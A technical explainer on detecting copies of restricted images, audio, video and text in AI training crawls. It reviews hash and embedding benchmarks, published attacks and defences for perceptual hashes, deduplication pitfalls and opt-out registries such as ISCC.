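| Edit | Loss for the matching winner | Loss for the descriptor winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crop | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Pasted onto another photograph | 0.07 | 0.43 |
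| Pasted into a screenshot | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Collage | 0.04 | 0.65 |

These losses are in average precision, where 1 is perfect, and they come from a simple model that subtracts a fixed penalty for each edit. In the actual results, each extra edit lowered the score by more than the one before. Still, the table shows how much comparing regions helps. The matching winner found the source about half the time when only 6% to 12% of the original image remained.

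Many false matches in the challenge were pairs of images that showed the same object or face from slightly different angles. Two press photographers standing side by side on the bridge would produce such a pair.

### Results in 2026

The 2021 methods are still hard to beat. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) compared 21 image methods on 98,985 product photographs. They altered 2,000 of these in 35 ways, from JPEG compression to a simulated photograph of a print. They set each method's cut-off so that it would wrongly match about one in ten million pairs of unrelated pictures, or about one false match per hundred queries against this collection.

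| Method | Storage per image | Altered copies found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pHash | 8 bytes | 37.3% |
| PDQ | 32 bytes | 49.5% |
| DINOv2-B, a general image embedding | 3 kilobytes | 65.0% |
| SSCD | 2 kilobytes | 71.2% |
| Winner of the 2021 descriptor track | 1 kilobyte | 75.5% |

The ISCC code, an international standard that some registries use, scored between pHash and PDQ. All the methods handled compression, resizing and colour changes almost perfectly, so most of the gap comes from geometric changes. With a central crop that kept 70% of each side, or about half the picture, SSCD ranked the original first in 98% of cases and PDQ in none. Rotating the picture by 15 degrees also reduced PDQ to 0%.

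No method worked well on pictures inside other pictures. When Kazempourradi and colleagues placed a photograph at half size on top of another one, the best method found the original 58% of the time. In a screenshot layout the best result was 18%, and the perceptual hashes found nothing in either case. People often share pictures this way, in a screenshot of a whole post or web page. If the screenshot shows only the press photograph, it is another re-encoded copy and even pHash should find it.

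Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested a case close to that of the second photographer. They took 1,000 other photographs of products already in the collection and checked how often each method matched them to the wrong picture. SSCD had the highest error rate, 0.7%, at a slightly different cut-off. These low rates are encouraging, but product photographs often differ more in angle and layout than two press pictures of the same moment, so they may be easier to tell apart.

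Whether a match counts as false also depends on the definition of a copy. The collection contained recoloured and rearranged versions of the same designs, such as one artwork on several phone cases. When Kazempourradi and colleagues treated these as separate works, they had to set much stricter cut-offs, and detection rates fell to between 17% and 24% for nearly every leading method. In enforcement, many of these variants would count as copies, so a registry would need to group them under one entry.

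Results on the 2021 benchmark look better. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) compares embeddings to narrow the million reference images to 400 candidates for each query. A second network then compares each candidate with the query patch by patch and keeps ten. The true source was among the 400 in 91.3% of cases and among the ten in 90.1%. The source is therefore usually easy to shortlist, but these figures don't measure how often a system would report it with few false matches. Methods trained on the benchmark's own data also have an advantage, because the same software library produced many of the training and test edits. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) still uses a version of SSCD as its baseline on this benchmark.

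### A crop and its original

Hamming distance and cosine similarity are the same in both directions, but copying is not. If someone crops the press photograph to the boat, which takes up 30% of the width and 40% of the height, the whole crop comes from the photograph but contains only 12% of it. For text, Jaccard similarity is also the same in both directions, whereas containment depends on which text is measured against the other.

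The direction of copying matters when the restriction covers only one of the two pictures. If the newspaper has restricted the full photograph, the restriction also covers the cut-out. But suppose a photographer releases a river scene for any use, and a magazine prints a crop of it and registers the crop as restricted. The scene is not a copy of the crop, so the magazine's restriction does not cover it. A program that relies on a similarity score alone would still exclude the photographer's freely available picture.

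To find out which picture is a crop of the other, a program can align them. An algorithm such as SIFT finds distinctive points, like corners, in each picture, and a second algorithm looks for the combination of shifting, scaling and rotating that lines up the most points. The program then measures how much of each picture the shared area covers. If it covers all of the first picture and 12% of the second, the first is a crop of the second. If it covers only part of each, that suggests both come from a larger picture.

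Alignment is less useful for removing false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues required at least 12 agreeing points before accepting a match from the smaller DINOv2 model. False matches among 26,820 queries fell from 180 to 104, and detection fell from 61.2% to 60.4%. Many of the remaining false matches involved variants of the same design, which share parts of a picture.

Matching crops can also link images that share no pixels. The left and right halves of the press photograph may each match the whole, so a program that groups linked images, as MONET's did, would put all three together. This is correct if the whole photograph is the restricted work, but if the restriction covers only the left half, the program would wrongly exclude the right half too.

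### Audio

The best-known method for recognising a recording, which the music app Shazam made popular, relies on spectral peaks:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping slices and measure how loud each frequency is in each slice. This gives a map of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other.
2. Keep only the peaks, the points that are louder than everything around them. Background noise and compression change the quiet parts of the map much more than the peaks.
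3. Pair each peak with a few that follow it. Store the two frequencies and the time between them as a hash, along with the moment when the pair occurs.
4. To identify a clip, look up its hashes in the index and subtract the time in the clip from the time in the stored recording. If the clip really starts 42 seconds into a song, many of the differences will be 42 seconds. Chance matches give scattered differences.

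Because only the differences matter, the method can find a short excerpt from anywhere in a recording. It is less reliable when the pitch or speed changes. Raising the pitch by two semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(2/12), or about 1.12, so a peak at 1,000 hertz moves to 1,122. Playing the recording 5% faster moves the peak to 1,050 hertz and also shortens the gaps between peaks. If the program rounds frequencies to steps of about 20 hertz, either change produces different hashes. Some newer tools, such as Panako, handle speed changes by storing relations among three peaks that stay the same when the whole recording is sped up or slowed down uniformly.

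Recording a song from a loudspeaker with a phone adds echo and noise and weakens the lowest and highest frequencies. Because the pitch and timing barely change, many peaks in the song's spectrogram should stay where they were.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested audio-matching methods on music and speech altered in 20 ways, including a pitch shift of two semitones, playback 5% faster, tempo changes of 10% in each direction and a simulated re-recording. Chromaprint, an open tool that encodes how the sound's energy is spread across frequency bands, matched 70.4% of the altered copies at a cut-off meant to give false matches for 1% of unregistered recordings. That average includes mild changes such as MP3 compression, so the rate for pitch and speed changes is probably lower.

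The test collection contained duplicates because the music archive listed some recordings under two entries. When Kazempourradi and colleagues treated these entries as different works, Chromaprint's detection rate fell to 36.4%, since the cut-off then had to reject even perfect matches. A registry of restricted music would have the same problem if two labels registered the same recording.

These methods identify recordings rather than compositions. Another choir's performance of one of Newton-Rex's pieces has different timing and a different balance of voices, so its peaks will not line up with those of his own recording. A restriction on the composition would cover both performances, but the fingerprint of one would not match the other.

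### Video

Most video methods treat a clip as a series of pictures. vPDQ computes a PDQ hash for one frame per second and measures what share of a clip's frames closely match frames in the stored video. It therefore shares PDQ's weakness to cropping and mirroring. Speeding up a video changes which frames vPDQ samples but hardly changes the pictures, so it interferes less with matching than speeding up audio does.

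Learned methods replace the hashes with embeddings such as SSCD and check that the matching frames appear in the same order, much as the chain method does for text. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, this approach dominated the 2023 Video Similarity Challenge in finding copied segments. It can locate a few seconds of restricted news footage inside a longer video, which one embedding for the whole clip would probably miss. But storage grows with the length of the video. An hour of video sampled once per second takes about 7 megabytes as SSCD embeddings, compared with about 115 kilobytes as PDQ hashes.

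## How matching holds up against deliberate alteration

The tests so far used edits that people and software make for ordinary reasons. Someone who wants to defeat a matcher can instead look for a change that makes it fail while the picture still looks right to a person.

### Who would try, and what they control

Reposters copy other people's work, often for money, and want to escape the owner's notice. In the usual case, which Jiang, Sun and colleagues describe in *RD-PHash*, monitoring services such as TinEye and Pixsy search the web for copies of an artist's pictures, and the reposter changes each copy slightly so that they miss it. The reposter usually doesn't know how the matcher works. Few reposters are likely to care whether an AI developer finds their copies, but a change that fools a monitoring service may also fool a developer that uses a similar hash. Ordinary edits are often enough,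 since pHash and PDQ fail on mirrored pictures and on screenshots of whole pages.

A company that sells training data may want to hide that its pictures came from a restricted source. It controls the pictures, metadata and recorded web addresses, and may know which check its customer runs. A developer that wants to hide a source runs the check itself, so it can choose a weak hash, set a very strict cut-off or skip the check. Rewriting text with a language model, which many developers do anyway, also removes most of the evidence. The attack studies below nearly all model people who upload or repost pictures, so they don't help much in judging how often suppliers or developers disguise a source.

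An attacker may instead want to block other people's content, for example by registering a picture whose hash matches a rival's photograph so that developers exclude both. Falsely claiming to own the photograph would be simpler. The attacker needs the photograph's hash, which anyone with the hashing software can compute from the published picture. Ordinary processing won't produce the match, because it changes a picture's hash only slightly. The motive is also weaker than on a social platform, where a false match can get a user reported. A blogger will probably never learn that a developer left her picture out of a training set, though a company that licenses pictures for training could lose sales.

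### NeuralHash in 2021

In 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to check photographs for known child abuse images before they reached iCloud. Researchers soon extracted the network from Apple's software. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) altered 10,000 ordinary photographs to try to give each the same hash as a picture in a stand-in database of 20,580 dog photographs, and succeeded with 90.8% of them. The altered pictures scored 0.96 on average for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, although some had noticeable patches of colour. The task was somewhat easier because the researchers chose, for each photograph, the dog picture with the closest hash.

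They also changed the hash of every photograph they tried, counting even a single changed bit as a success. A matcher that tolerates small differences would still catch a copy with one changed bit. But when they aimed to change more than half of the 96 bits, they again succeeded every time, with a similarity of about 0.96. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) carried out both kinds of attack without access to the network's parameters.

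According to the computer-vision company Roboflow, Apple replied that a second, independent network on its servers would check each match before a person saw it. Apple later withdrew the plan.

### Hiding a copy

Later studies distinguish white-box attackers, who know exactly how the matcher works, from black-box attackers, who can only submit pictures and look at the results, or try changes that worked on another matcher.

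*Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attacked four hashes with 50 photographs each, treating NeuralHash as a white box and the others as black boxes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) used 100 photographs and set stricter limits, allowing the attacker only slight changes and at most about 5,000 submitted versions of each picture. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight neural matchers, including the copy-detection embedding SSCD. The table shows the share of copies that each attack hid.

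| Matcher | Zhang and colleagues | Madden and colleagues, best attack | Sun and colleagues, black box | Sun and colleagues, white box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pHash | 100% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| PDQ | 100% | 1% | not tested | not tested |
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 92% | not tested | not tested |
| NeuralHash | 100% | 28% | 35% | 100% |
| DINOHash | not tested | not tested | 16% | 100% |
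| SSCD | not tested | not tested | 73% | 100% |

Madden and colleagues conclude that the hashes they tested are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% figure for PhotoDNA. Their PDQ result is more convincing. They point out that an earlier attack hid 73% of copies from PDQ, but only by submitting up to eight million versions of a picture.

The amount of visible change explains much of the remaining disagreement about PDQ. Zhang and colleagues had to alter pictures most to escape PDQ, scoring 0.45 to 0.49 on LPIPS. This measures perceived difference, and 0 means identical. Hiding a copy from PhotoDNA or NeuralHash took much less change, about 0.2. Sun and colleagues describe visible changes in texture in pictures that average only 0.27. The subject of the pictures altered to escape PDQ was still recognisable, but a reposter who sells art prints might not accept the damage.

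PDQ may also be easier to fool in use than both studies suggest. They counted a copy as hidden only if more than 77 (Madden) or 92 (Zhang) of the 256 bits in its hash changed. Meta's vPDQ has a limit of 31 bits, so a much smaller change would be enough to evade it.

SSCD's result matters most for training data because the makers of the image dataset MONET used it to remove duplicates. SSCD missed only 0.5% of copies altered by the edits in Sun and colleagues' own test, such as compression, cropping and rotation. But it was the easiest of the eight for an attacker to fool without knowing how it works.

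### Forcing a false match

Zhang and colleagues also altered 50 photographs so that they would match unrelated ones. They succeeded every time with pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, and 92% to 98% of the time with NeuralHash. Creating a false match took about four minutes for PDQ on a desktop processor, and about half an hour for PhotoDNA at a stricter cut-off than in the main test. Earlier researchers had needed about four hours on a graphics processor for PhotoDNA and succeeded 90% of the time.

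Madden and colleagues, by contrast, never forced a match with any of their three hashes, but the two studies defined a match very differently. Madden and colleagues required the hashes to differ in fewer than 10% of their bits, or about 26 bits for PDQ, while Zhang and colleagues accepted up to 92. Zhang and colleagues' search stopped once the difference fell below 92 bits, so the study doesn't show whether more time would have brought the hashes within Meta's limit of 31. A strict cut-off makes false matches harder to force, but it also makes copies easier to hide.

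Embeddings are vulnerable to the same attack when the attacker has the embedding network. Andriushchenko, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *ARIA* that changes too small to notice can give unrelated pictures closely matching fingerprints. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) tested a range of general image embeddings and found that better models were only slightly more resistant to such attacks.

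Some false matches happen without an attacker. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports several pairs of different human faces with identical NeuralHash codes, found after hashing only about 65,000 pictures. If the 96 bits of a NeuralHash code behaved randomly, finding the first such pair should have taken about 280 trillion pictures. For PhotoDNA, the paper reports close matches after 25,000 to 131,000 pictures, depending on the cut-off for a match. An agency that registers portraits could therefore block other photographers' portraits by accident.

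### Training a more robust matcher

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks as it learns. At each step, the training program searches for a tiny change to a picture that would make the network represent two copies of it differently, then adjusts the network so that the change no longer does so. Andriushchenko and colleagues used this method to train ARIA and compared it with a network trained on the same million images without the attacks. Both networks had to find the originals of distorted photographs in a database with two million other pictures.

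| | Right original ranked first, no attack | Right original ranked first, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| ARIA | 96.4% | 83.0% |

In the main test, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In a smaller test, the share of pictures matched fell to 51% when the limit was 16 steps and to 10% at 32. Every picture in the main test had an original in the database, so it didn't measure how often ARIA would match a picture that has none. Training took about twice as long, but matching is no slower.

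Adversarial training has not solved the problem of deliberate alteration. *DINOHash* (2025) introduced an adversarially trained hash and described it as resistant to attack, but the hash detected none of the copies in Sun and colleagues' white-box test.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) went further in *CertPHash*, training networks for which they could prove that no change below a given size would hide a copy. Their attacks on an undefended network that imitated PhotoDNA hid 89% of copies and forced matches for 90% of pictures. With certified training, these figures fell to 1% and 19%. However, the pictures were only 64 pixels wide, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that each bit of the certified version of PDQ carries at most half the information it could, which leaves fewer distinct codes to tell pictures apart.

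In Sun and colleagues' test, that version matched every pair of unrelated pictures, which makes it useless as a matcher. The certified PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, each picture in a crawl would falsely match about 59,000 out of a million registered pictures.

Jiang and colleagues propose a smaller fix for pHash and PDQ. These hashes compute their bits from weights, and most of the weights are close to the threshold that decides whether a bit is 0 or 1, so a slight change to the picture can flip many bits. Their version first mixes the weights together in fixed proportions, which leaves fewer of them near the threshold. It cut the number of bits an attacker could flip by up to 71% and takes fewer than ten lines of code. They tested it on 1,000 images and counted flipped bits, so it is still unknown how many more copies it would find.

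### Defences around an existing matcher

Sun and colleagues' own defence, DualShield, does not change the network. Before publishing a picture, the owner alters it faintly in a way that makes the matcher harder to fool. The matcher then compares the published picture with a suspected copy many times, adding random noise each time, and takes the majority result. Averaged over the eight matchers, the share of copies that escaped detection fell from 98.6% to 11.8% for white-box attackers and from 20.6% to 1.3% for black-box ones.

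The method raised the share of ordinary edits that SSCD missed from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly crops and rotations. It also can't protect photographs that are already online, and its repeated comparisons would be too slow for more than a shortlist of candidates.

The remaining success rates probably also understate what attackers can do. On the defended SSCD, black-box attacks hid 5.9% of copies and white-box attacks hid 3.3%. An attacker with full knowledge of the matcher can use the black-box attack too, so a white-box attack that hides at least 5.9% must exist.

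A system can combine the results of several matchers. Suppose two matchers each miss 30% of altered copies, and their misses are unrelated. If a match from either one is enough to flag a picture, the system misses only 9% of copies but makes the false matches of both. If both must match, false matches become very rare, but the system misses 51% of copies. Apple's second network was used in this stricter way, which protects against forced matches but makes altered copies easier to hide. In practice, the misses overlap because a change that defeats one network often defeats others.

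*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) blends the scores of three networks that capture local layout, general content and texture. The blended score held up better than SSCD when pictures were flipped or partly covered, but the test used only ordinary edits, not deliberate attacks. Running three networks takes more computing, though deduplication accounted for only a small part of the computing used for MONET.

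**Secret parameters.** An attacker who can't get hold of the matcher has to guess. A developer is in a better position than Apple was, because it runs the matcher on its own servers and a reposter never sees the result. That advantage disappears if the developer uses a public network such as SSCD. A secret function can also become known. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that produces the same results as Microsoft's undisclosed one on a large set of test images, and lists its weaknesses.

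Secrecy has a further cost in this setting, since outsiders can't check whether a secret cut-off is reasonable.

Madden and colleagues tested a related idea, flipping 10% of the hash bits at random so that an attacker gets unreliable feedback. The best attack on PhotoDNA then hid 27% of copies, down from 92%. But if the matcher compares these altered hashes, copies that nobody tried to disguise also become harder to match. For PDQ, the flips alone add about 26 bits of difference, close to the 31 that Meta allows for a match. A thumbnail that normally differs by 18 bits would differ by about 40 and no longer match.

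A human reviewer can dismiss a forced match at a glance because the two pictures look nothing alike. Harder cases, such as two press photographs of the same boat, take longer. At ten seconds a pair, reviewing a million flagged pairs would take about 2,800 hours, and Struppek and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately flood reviewers with false alarms. Reviewing only contested matches takes less time, but a blogger who never learns of the exclusion can't contest it. Review also doesn't catch hidden copies, because reviewers see only the matches that the program reports.

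### Does evasion matter if most copies are innocent?

Neither MONET nor the attack studies show how often people alter restricted work to hide it. About four-fifths of the duplicates that MONET's makers removed had the same web address or matched under pHash, so they differed little if at all. This gives some support to the argument that developers should ignore attackers because most people who repost restricted work crop or compress it without meaning to hide anything. But the count leaves out every copy that the matchers missed, including any that somebody had hidden. In the attack studies, the researchers chose the edits themselves and didn't collect altered copies from the web.

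Even without knowing what share of copies are deliberately altered, one can calculate how large that share must be for a defence to reduce the total number of missed copies. A defence finds more of the attacked copies but may miss more of the ordinary ones. If it misses an extra *a* percentage points of ordinary copies and finds an extra *b* points of attacked ones, the attacked share must exceed *a*/(*a* + *b*). For ARIA that threshold is 1.4/(1.4 + 81.7), or 1.7%.

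| Defence | Ordinary copies missed, before → after | Attacked copies missed, before → after | Attacked share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARIA | 2.2% → 3.6% | 98.7% → 17.0% | 1.7% |
| DualShield on DINOHash, white box | 0.5% → 2.8% | 100% → 14.0% | 2.6% |
| DualShield on SSCD, white box | 0.5% → 23.6% | 100% → 3.3% | 19% |
| DualShield on SSCD, black box | 0.5% → 23.6% | 73.1% → 5.9% | 26% |

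The argument is a good reason not to add DualShield to SSCD unless attackers make at least a fifth of the copies. It is much weaker against adversarial training, which is worth using if one copy in sixty is an attack. These shares are rough because the tests used different pictures and edits.

The share of pictures that are deliberately altered may also grow. Nobody gains much today by hiding a photograph from a training pipeline, but if developers began to reject collections that contained restricted pictures, suppliers would have a reason to disguise them, and a single supplier could alter millions of files. A tailored attack takes several minutes per picture, so attacking a million pictures would take one desktop computer years. A supplier would more likely apply a quick, ordinary edit to everything. Matching that handles crops, flips and screenshots well would then help detect deliberate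 disguises as well as careless copying.

None of this constrains a developer that wants to miss copies, because the developer chooses the matcher and the cut-off. To catch this, someone outside the company would have to repeat the check on the training data or inspect the provenance log.

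## Applying matches to a web crawl, and opt-out registries

A developer that wants to comply still has to decide what to do when a page in its crawl matches a restricted work. Deduplication is the natural stage for this decision because it already groups similar pages. As usually built, though, it can erase a restriction that the crawler recorded correctly.

### How deduplication loses a restriction

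Deduplication software typically merges matching pairs of pages into groups, then keeps one page per group and deletes the others. If page A matches page B and page B matches page C, all three end up in the same group, even if A and C have nothing in common.

Suppose the newspaper lets search engines crawl its site but adds `ai-train=no` to its robots.txt. The crawler collects the flood article with that signal and the aggregator's copy without one. The software groups the two pages, and if it keeps only the aggregator's copy, the article enters the training set with no restriction attached.

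An older copy of a page can also lack the restriction that the current page carries. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), a report on an open language model, describes cleaning 99 snapshots of Common Crawl down to about 6.4 billion documents. If the newspaper opted out in 2024, earlier snapshots contain the same article at the same address without the signal. A developer can apply the newest signal for an address to every older copy, much as the Apertus team did for large domains.

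The surviving copy may even be used in training more than once. The K2 Team recommends repeating documents in training according to their quality, and treats the number of years a document persists as a simple sign of quality. Articles in a newspaper's archive would score well on that measure.

### Two rules, five pages

The software links two pages if at least half of the 5-word runs in one also occur in the other, and it keeps the longest page in each group of linked pages. A developer could drop a whole group if any page in it is restricted, or check only the page that the software keeps. The table applies both rules to five pages.

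| Page | Text | Restricted? | Drop the whole group | Check only the kept page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper | Flood article, 500 words | Yes | Dropped | Deleted as a duplicate |
| Aggregator | The same article | No | Dropped | Deleted as a duplicate |
| Town website | The article, then a 300-word safety notice from the fire service | No | Dropped | Kept |
| Fire service | The safety notice, free for anyone to reuse | No | Dropped | Deleted as a duplicate |
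| School newsletter | The notice, plus 100 words by the school | No | Dropped | Deleted as a duplicate |

The town's page links the article to the notice, so all five pages form one group. Dropping the group removes every copy of the article, but also two pages that contain none of it. Checking only the kept page lets the complete article into the training set. If the software had kept the newspaper's page instead, the check would have removed it, and the training set would have lost the safety notice as well as the article.

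A better procedure is to compare each page in the group directly with the restricted article before the software chooses which page to keep. This removes the first three pages and leaves the other two for ordinary deduplication.

Comparing each page directly with the original can miss copies that a chain of matches would find. Suppose one site reposts the flood article with 50 consecutive words replaced, a second site copies the first and replaces the next 50, and so on. Each repost has a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 to the one before, which just meets the usual cut-off. The fourth has a similarity of only 0.42 to the original, although 300 of its 500 words are still the newspaper's. Containment handles this case better because the fourth repost still contains 59% of the article's 5-word runs. A developer could therefore use chains to collect candidates and containment to decide which are copies.

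### Over-blocking by whole groups

Matching can group unrelated pages that share boilerplate. For example, if two online shops each describe a different kettle in 50 words above the same 450-word returns policy, the pages have a similarity of 0.82, and a program with a cut-off of 0.8 links them. If either shop opts out, dropping the group removes both pages. Stripping repeated passages before matching avoids most such links.

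Removing boilerplate doesn't help when the shared text is the main content, as with a manufacturer's product description that many shops copy. Shoptet's default line against AI training appears on about 60% of the Czech shops on that platform. If two Czech Shoptet shops use the same description, the chance that at least one has the line is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Dropping all the matching pages would then also remove the manufacturer's own page, although the manufacturer never objected.

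The same arithmetic applies to any widely copied text. Suppose a text appears on 20 sites that opt out independently. At the Czech rate of 3.82%, the chance that at least one opts out is 54%. At the German rate of 0.70%, it is 13%, rising to about 50% for a text on 100 sites. The more widely a text is copied, the more likely it is that one site's opt-out blocks it everywhere, whoever wrote it. Statutes, old poems and software licences would be among the first texts blocked.

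When an article is syndicated, it can be unclear whose opt-out counts. A news agency may sell one report to 30 newspapers, some of which bar AI training across their whole sites, and may also license it to an AI developer. Applying one newspaper's opt-out to every copy would override the agency's decision, even though the agency owns the report. But if the agency has reserved its rights, the restriction should apply to every copy, including those on the sites of newspapers that never opted out.

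Licensed copies are simpler to handle. If a developer pays for a newspaper's archive, the files will match restricted pages on the newspaper's site, so the developer must exempt them. It should also exempt a picture that a photographer published under an open licence and a newspaper then printed on a restricted site.

Article 4 requires the reservation to come from the rights holder, so a restriction should spread from one copy to another only if the rights holder set it. A line in robots.txt doesn't show who owns each item on a site, so the developer needs that information from another source, such as a registry.

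### Rare matches in a billion items

Matching produces errors even with a perfect record of ownership, and they add up over a web-sized crawl. Suppose a crawl of a billion items contains one million copies of restricted works. A matcher with 90% recall finds 900,000 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also wrongly flags 999,000 of the 999 million unrelated items. Precision is 900,000/1,899,000, or 47%, so more than half of the reported matches are wrong.

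Lowering the false-positive rate fixes this quickly, if the matcher can manage it without losing recall:

| Unrelated items flagged | Wrong matches | Precision | Error rate needed per comparison, with a million registered works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999,000 | 47% | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99,900 | 90% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,990 | 98.9% | 1 in 100 billion |
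| 1 in a million | 999 | 99.9% | 1 in a trillion |

The last column is much stricter than the first because the program compares every item with every registered work, and each comparison could produce a false match. A registry with ten million works would need error rates another ten times lower.

Morra and Lamberti (2019), in *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection*, argue that researchers often overlook the need for a very low false-positive rate. A collection of a million images contains about 500 billion pairs, so even a false-positive rate of one in a billion would produce about 500 false matches. Their best method found 96% of near-duplicates with a false-positive rate of 1.43 in a million. At that rate, a million images would produce about 715,000 false matches, compared with roughly 23,000 true near-duplicate pairs in the benchmark they used.

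About four-fifths of those true pairs are also the wrong kind for enforcement, because they are separate photographs of one scene. Morra and Lamberti counted these as near-duplicates because they were interested in insurance fraud, where a claimant may photograph the same damage twice. For copyright, two photographers' pictures of the rescue boat should not match.

Newer methods are better but still fall short of the rates in the table. In a 2026 comparison by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the best image method found 75.5% of altered copies with a cut-off set to allow about one false match in ten million pairs. Against a registry of a million pictures, the same cut-off would wrongly match about one crawled picture in ten.

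A slower second check on the flagged items can improve precision. In that comparison, aligning the pictures point by point removed 42% of one model's false matches and about 1% of its true ones. At those rates, precision in the billion-item example would rise from 47% to about 61%. Requiring runs of identical words should work better for text, because independent reports rarely share long passages.

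At 47% precision, the matcher wrongly excludes 999,000 items, which is 0.1% of the crawl, so a developer that drops them loses almost nothing. A developer that only wants to avoid trouble could accept far lower precision. The errors matter more if each match triggers a licence payment, a notice to the site owner or an accusation of infringement, or if they fall repeatedly on the same people, such as photographers who cover the same events as a large agency. The matcher in this example also misses 100,000 restricted copies.

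### Registries keyed by web address

An opt-out registry is a list that rights holders add to and developers check. The company Spawning built an early one, the Do Not Train registry, which lists the web addresses of media files. Spawning's software checks the list as a developer downloads a training set.

Listing addresses suits the way developers assemble image collections, as Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains. LAION-5B, for example, is a table of billions of image links and captions that doesn't record the page where each image appeared. Developers download the images directly from the servers that store them, often long after a crawler read the pages, so they would usually never see the original site's robots.txt. They can check each image's address before downloading the file, and so avoid downloading any that are listed.

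Registering an address covers only the copy at that address. Spawning acknowledges that rights holders have no effective way to register a rule such as "never use any image that looks exactly like this one". The photographer would have to find and register the travel blog's copy of her press photograph, then do the same for every other repost. If the blog moves to a new address, she has to find and register that copy again.

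The registry also doesn't reliably check who is registering. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association, argues that anyone could register other people's content and that reported outages make a central registry unreliable for continuous use. It also says that looking up items one by one takes too long for a web-scale crawl.

### The International Standard Content Code

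A registry can instead identify a work by a code computed from its content, so that one entry covers copies at any address. The leading candidate is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), published as ISO 24138 in 2024. The software is free, and anyone with the file can compute its code. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry*, a post that argues for this approach, lists five components. Each reacts differently when the travel blogger's software saves the press photograph at a smaller size and drops its metadata:

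| Component | Computed from | After the blogger's upload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-Code | Title and other descriptive metadata, where available | Lost or changed |
| Semantic-Code | Meaning | Should stay similar |
| Content-Code | The picture, text, sound or video itself | Should stay nearly the same |
| Data-Code | The raw bytes of the file | Changes, because compression rewrites the bytes |
| Instance-Code | A checksum of the exact file | Changes completely |

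For reposted copies, then, nearly everything depends on the Content-Code, since the other widely used components describe the file or its labels.

To opt out, a rights holder computes the code, creates a record in the registry and attaches the restriction to it. She can do this in a web browser without uploading the work. If she later sells a licence or changes her mind, she updates the record, and the change applies to every copy that matches. A developer downloads an item, computes its code and looks it up. Because the lookup happens after the download, it can keep the item out of training but cannot stop the developer from making that first copy.

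The lookup also has to tolerate small differences. In pHash, the perceptual hash closest to ISCC's image code, a thumbnail's code differs from the original's by an average of 1.6 of 64 bits, so a search for the identical code would miss many thumbnails. One fast solution is to split the 64 bits into four blocks of 16. Two codes that differ in at most three bits must match in at least one block, so the program only has to compare an image's code with registry entries that share a block with it. In a registry of 6.5 million images, each lookup would take about 400 comparisons if the codes are spread evenly.

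### Whether the code survives cropping

According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, layered fingerprints like ISCC can recognise a work despite "format changes, compression, cropping, and minor edits". The way ISCC computes its image code makes the claim about cropping doubtful. *Investigate International Standard Content Code (ISCC)*, an entry in Phabricator, the task tracker of Wikimedia's developers, describes how the software turns the picture the right way up, puts a white background behind any transparent areas, trims empty borders and then follows the pHash method. A Wikimedia contributor switched off the preparation steps, made ISCC and a common pHash program shrink the picture in the same way, and got identical codes from both.

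ISCC's border trimming is an improvement over pHash, because a plain black frame changes about a quarter of pHash's bits, while ISCC should remove the frame before computing anything. But ISCC removes only empty borders and has no step that restores missing parts of the scene. If someone crops out part of the river or the boat, it should fail much as pHash does. This fits the comparison by Kazempourradi and colleagues, in which ISCC scored below PDQ, and PDQ never ranked the original first after a large crop. The ISCC project has its own benchmark, TwinSpect, but a comparison by people who don't maintain the code is better evidence on this point.

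Bitkom also calls ISCC "collision-prone", meaning that unrelated items can get matching codes. It gives no figures, but tests of pHash partly support the claim. Among roughly 50 million pairs of unrelated photographs, McKeown and Buchanan found one pair that differed in only six bits. If that rate is typical, a registry of a million pictures searched at a distance of six bits would wrongly match one crawled picture in 50. One pair is weak evidence for a rate, however. A stricter distance would produce fewer errors, though the MONET team found false matches even at one bit.

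A registry could store a copy-detection embedding next to the ISCC code and use it to match crops. The embedding would take about 2 kilobytes per picture, compared with 8 bytes for the code. Everyone would also have to compute embeddings with the same network, so it would be hard to replace that network with a better one.

### The Commission's feasibility study

In July 2026 the European Commission published a year-long study of an EU registry for opt-outs from text and data mining. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop. They found current opt-out methods "frequently fragmented" and often ineffective, and concluded that a registry based on fingerprints such as ISCC could be useful. The study's claim for fingerprints is more careful than the blog's. It says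 the codes stay stable across file name changes, format conversions and near-identical copies.

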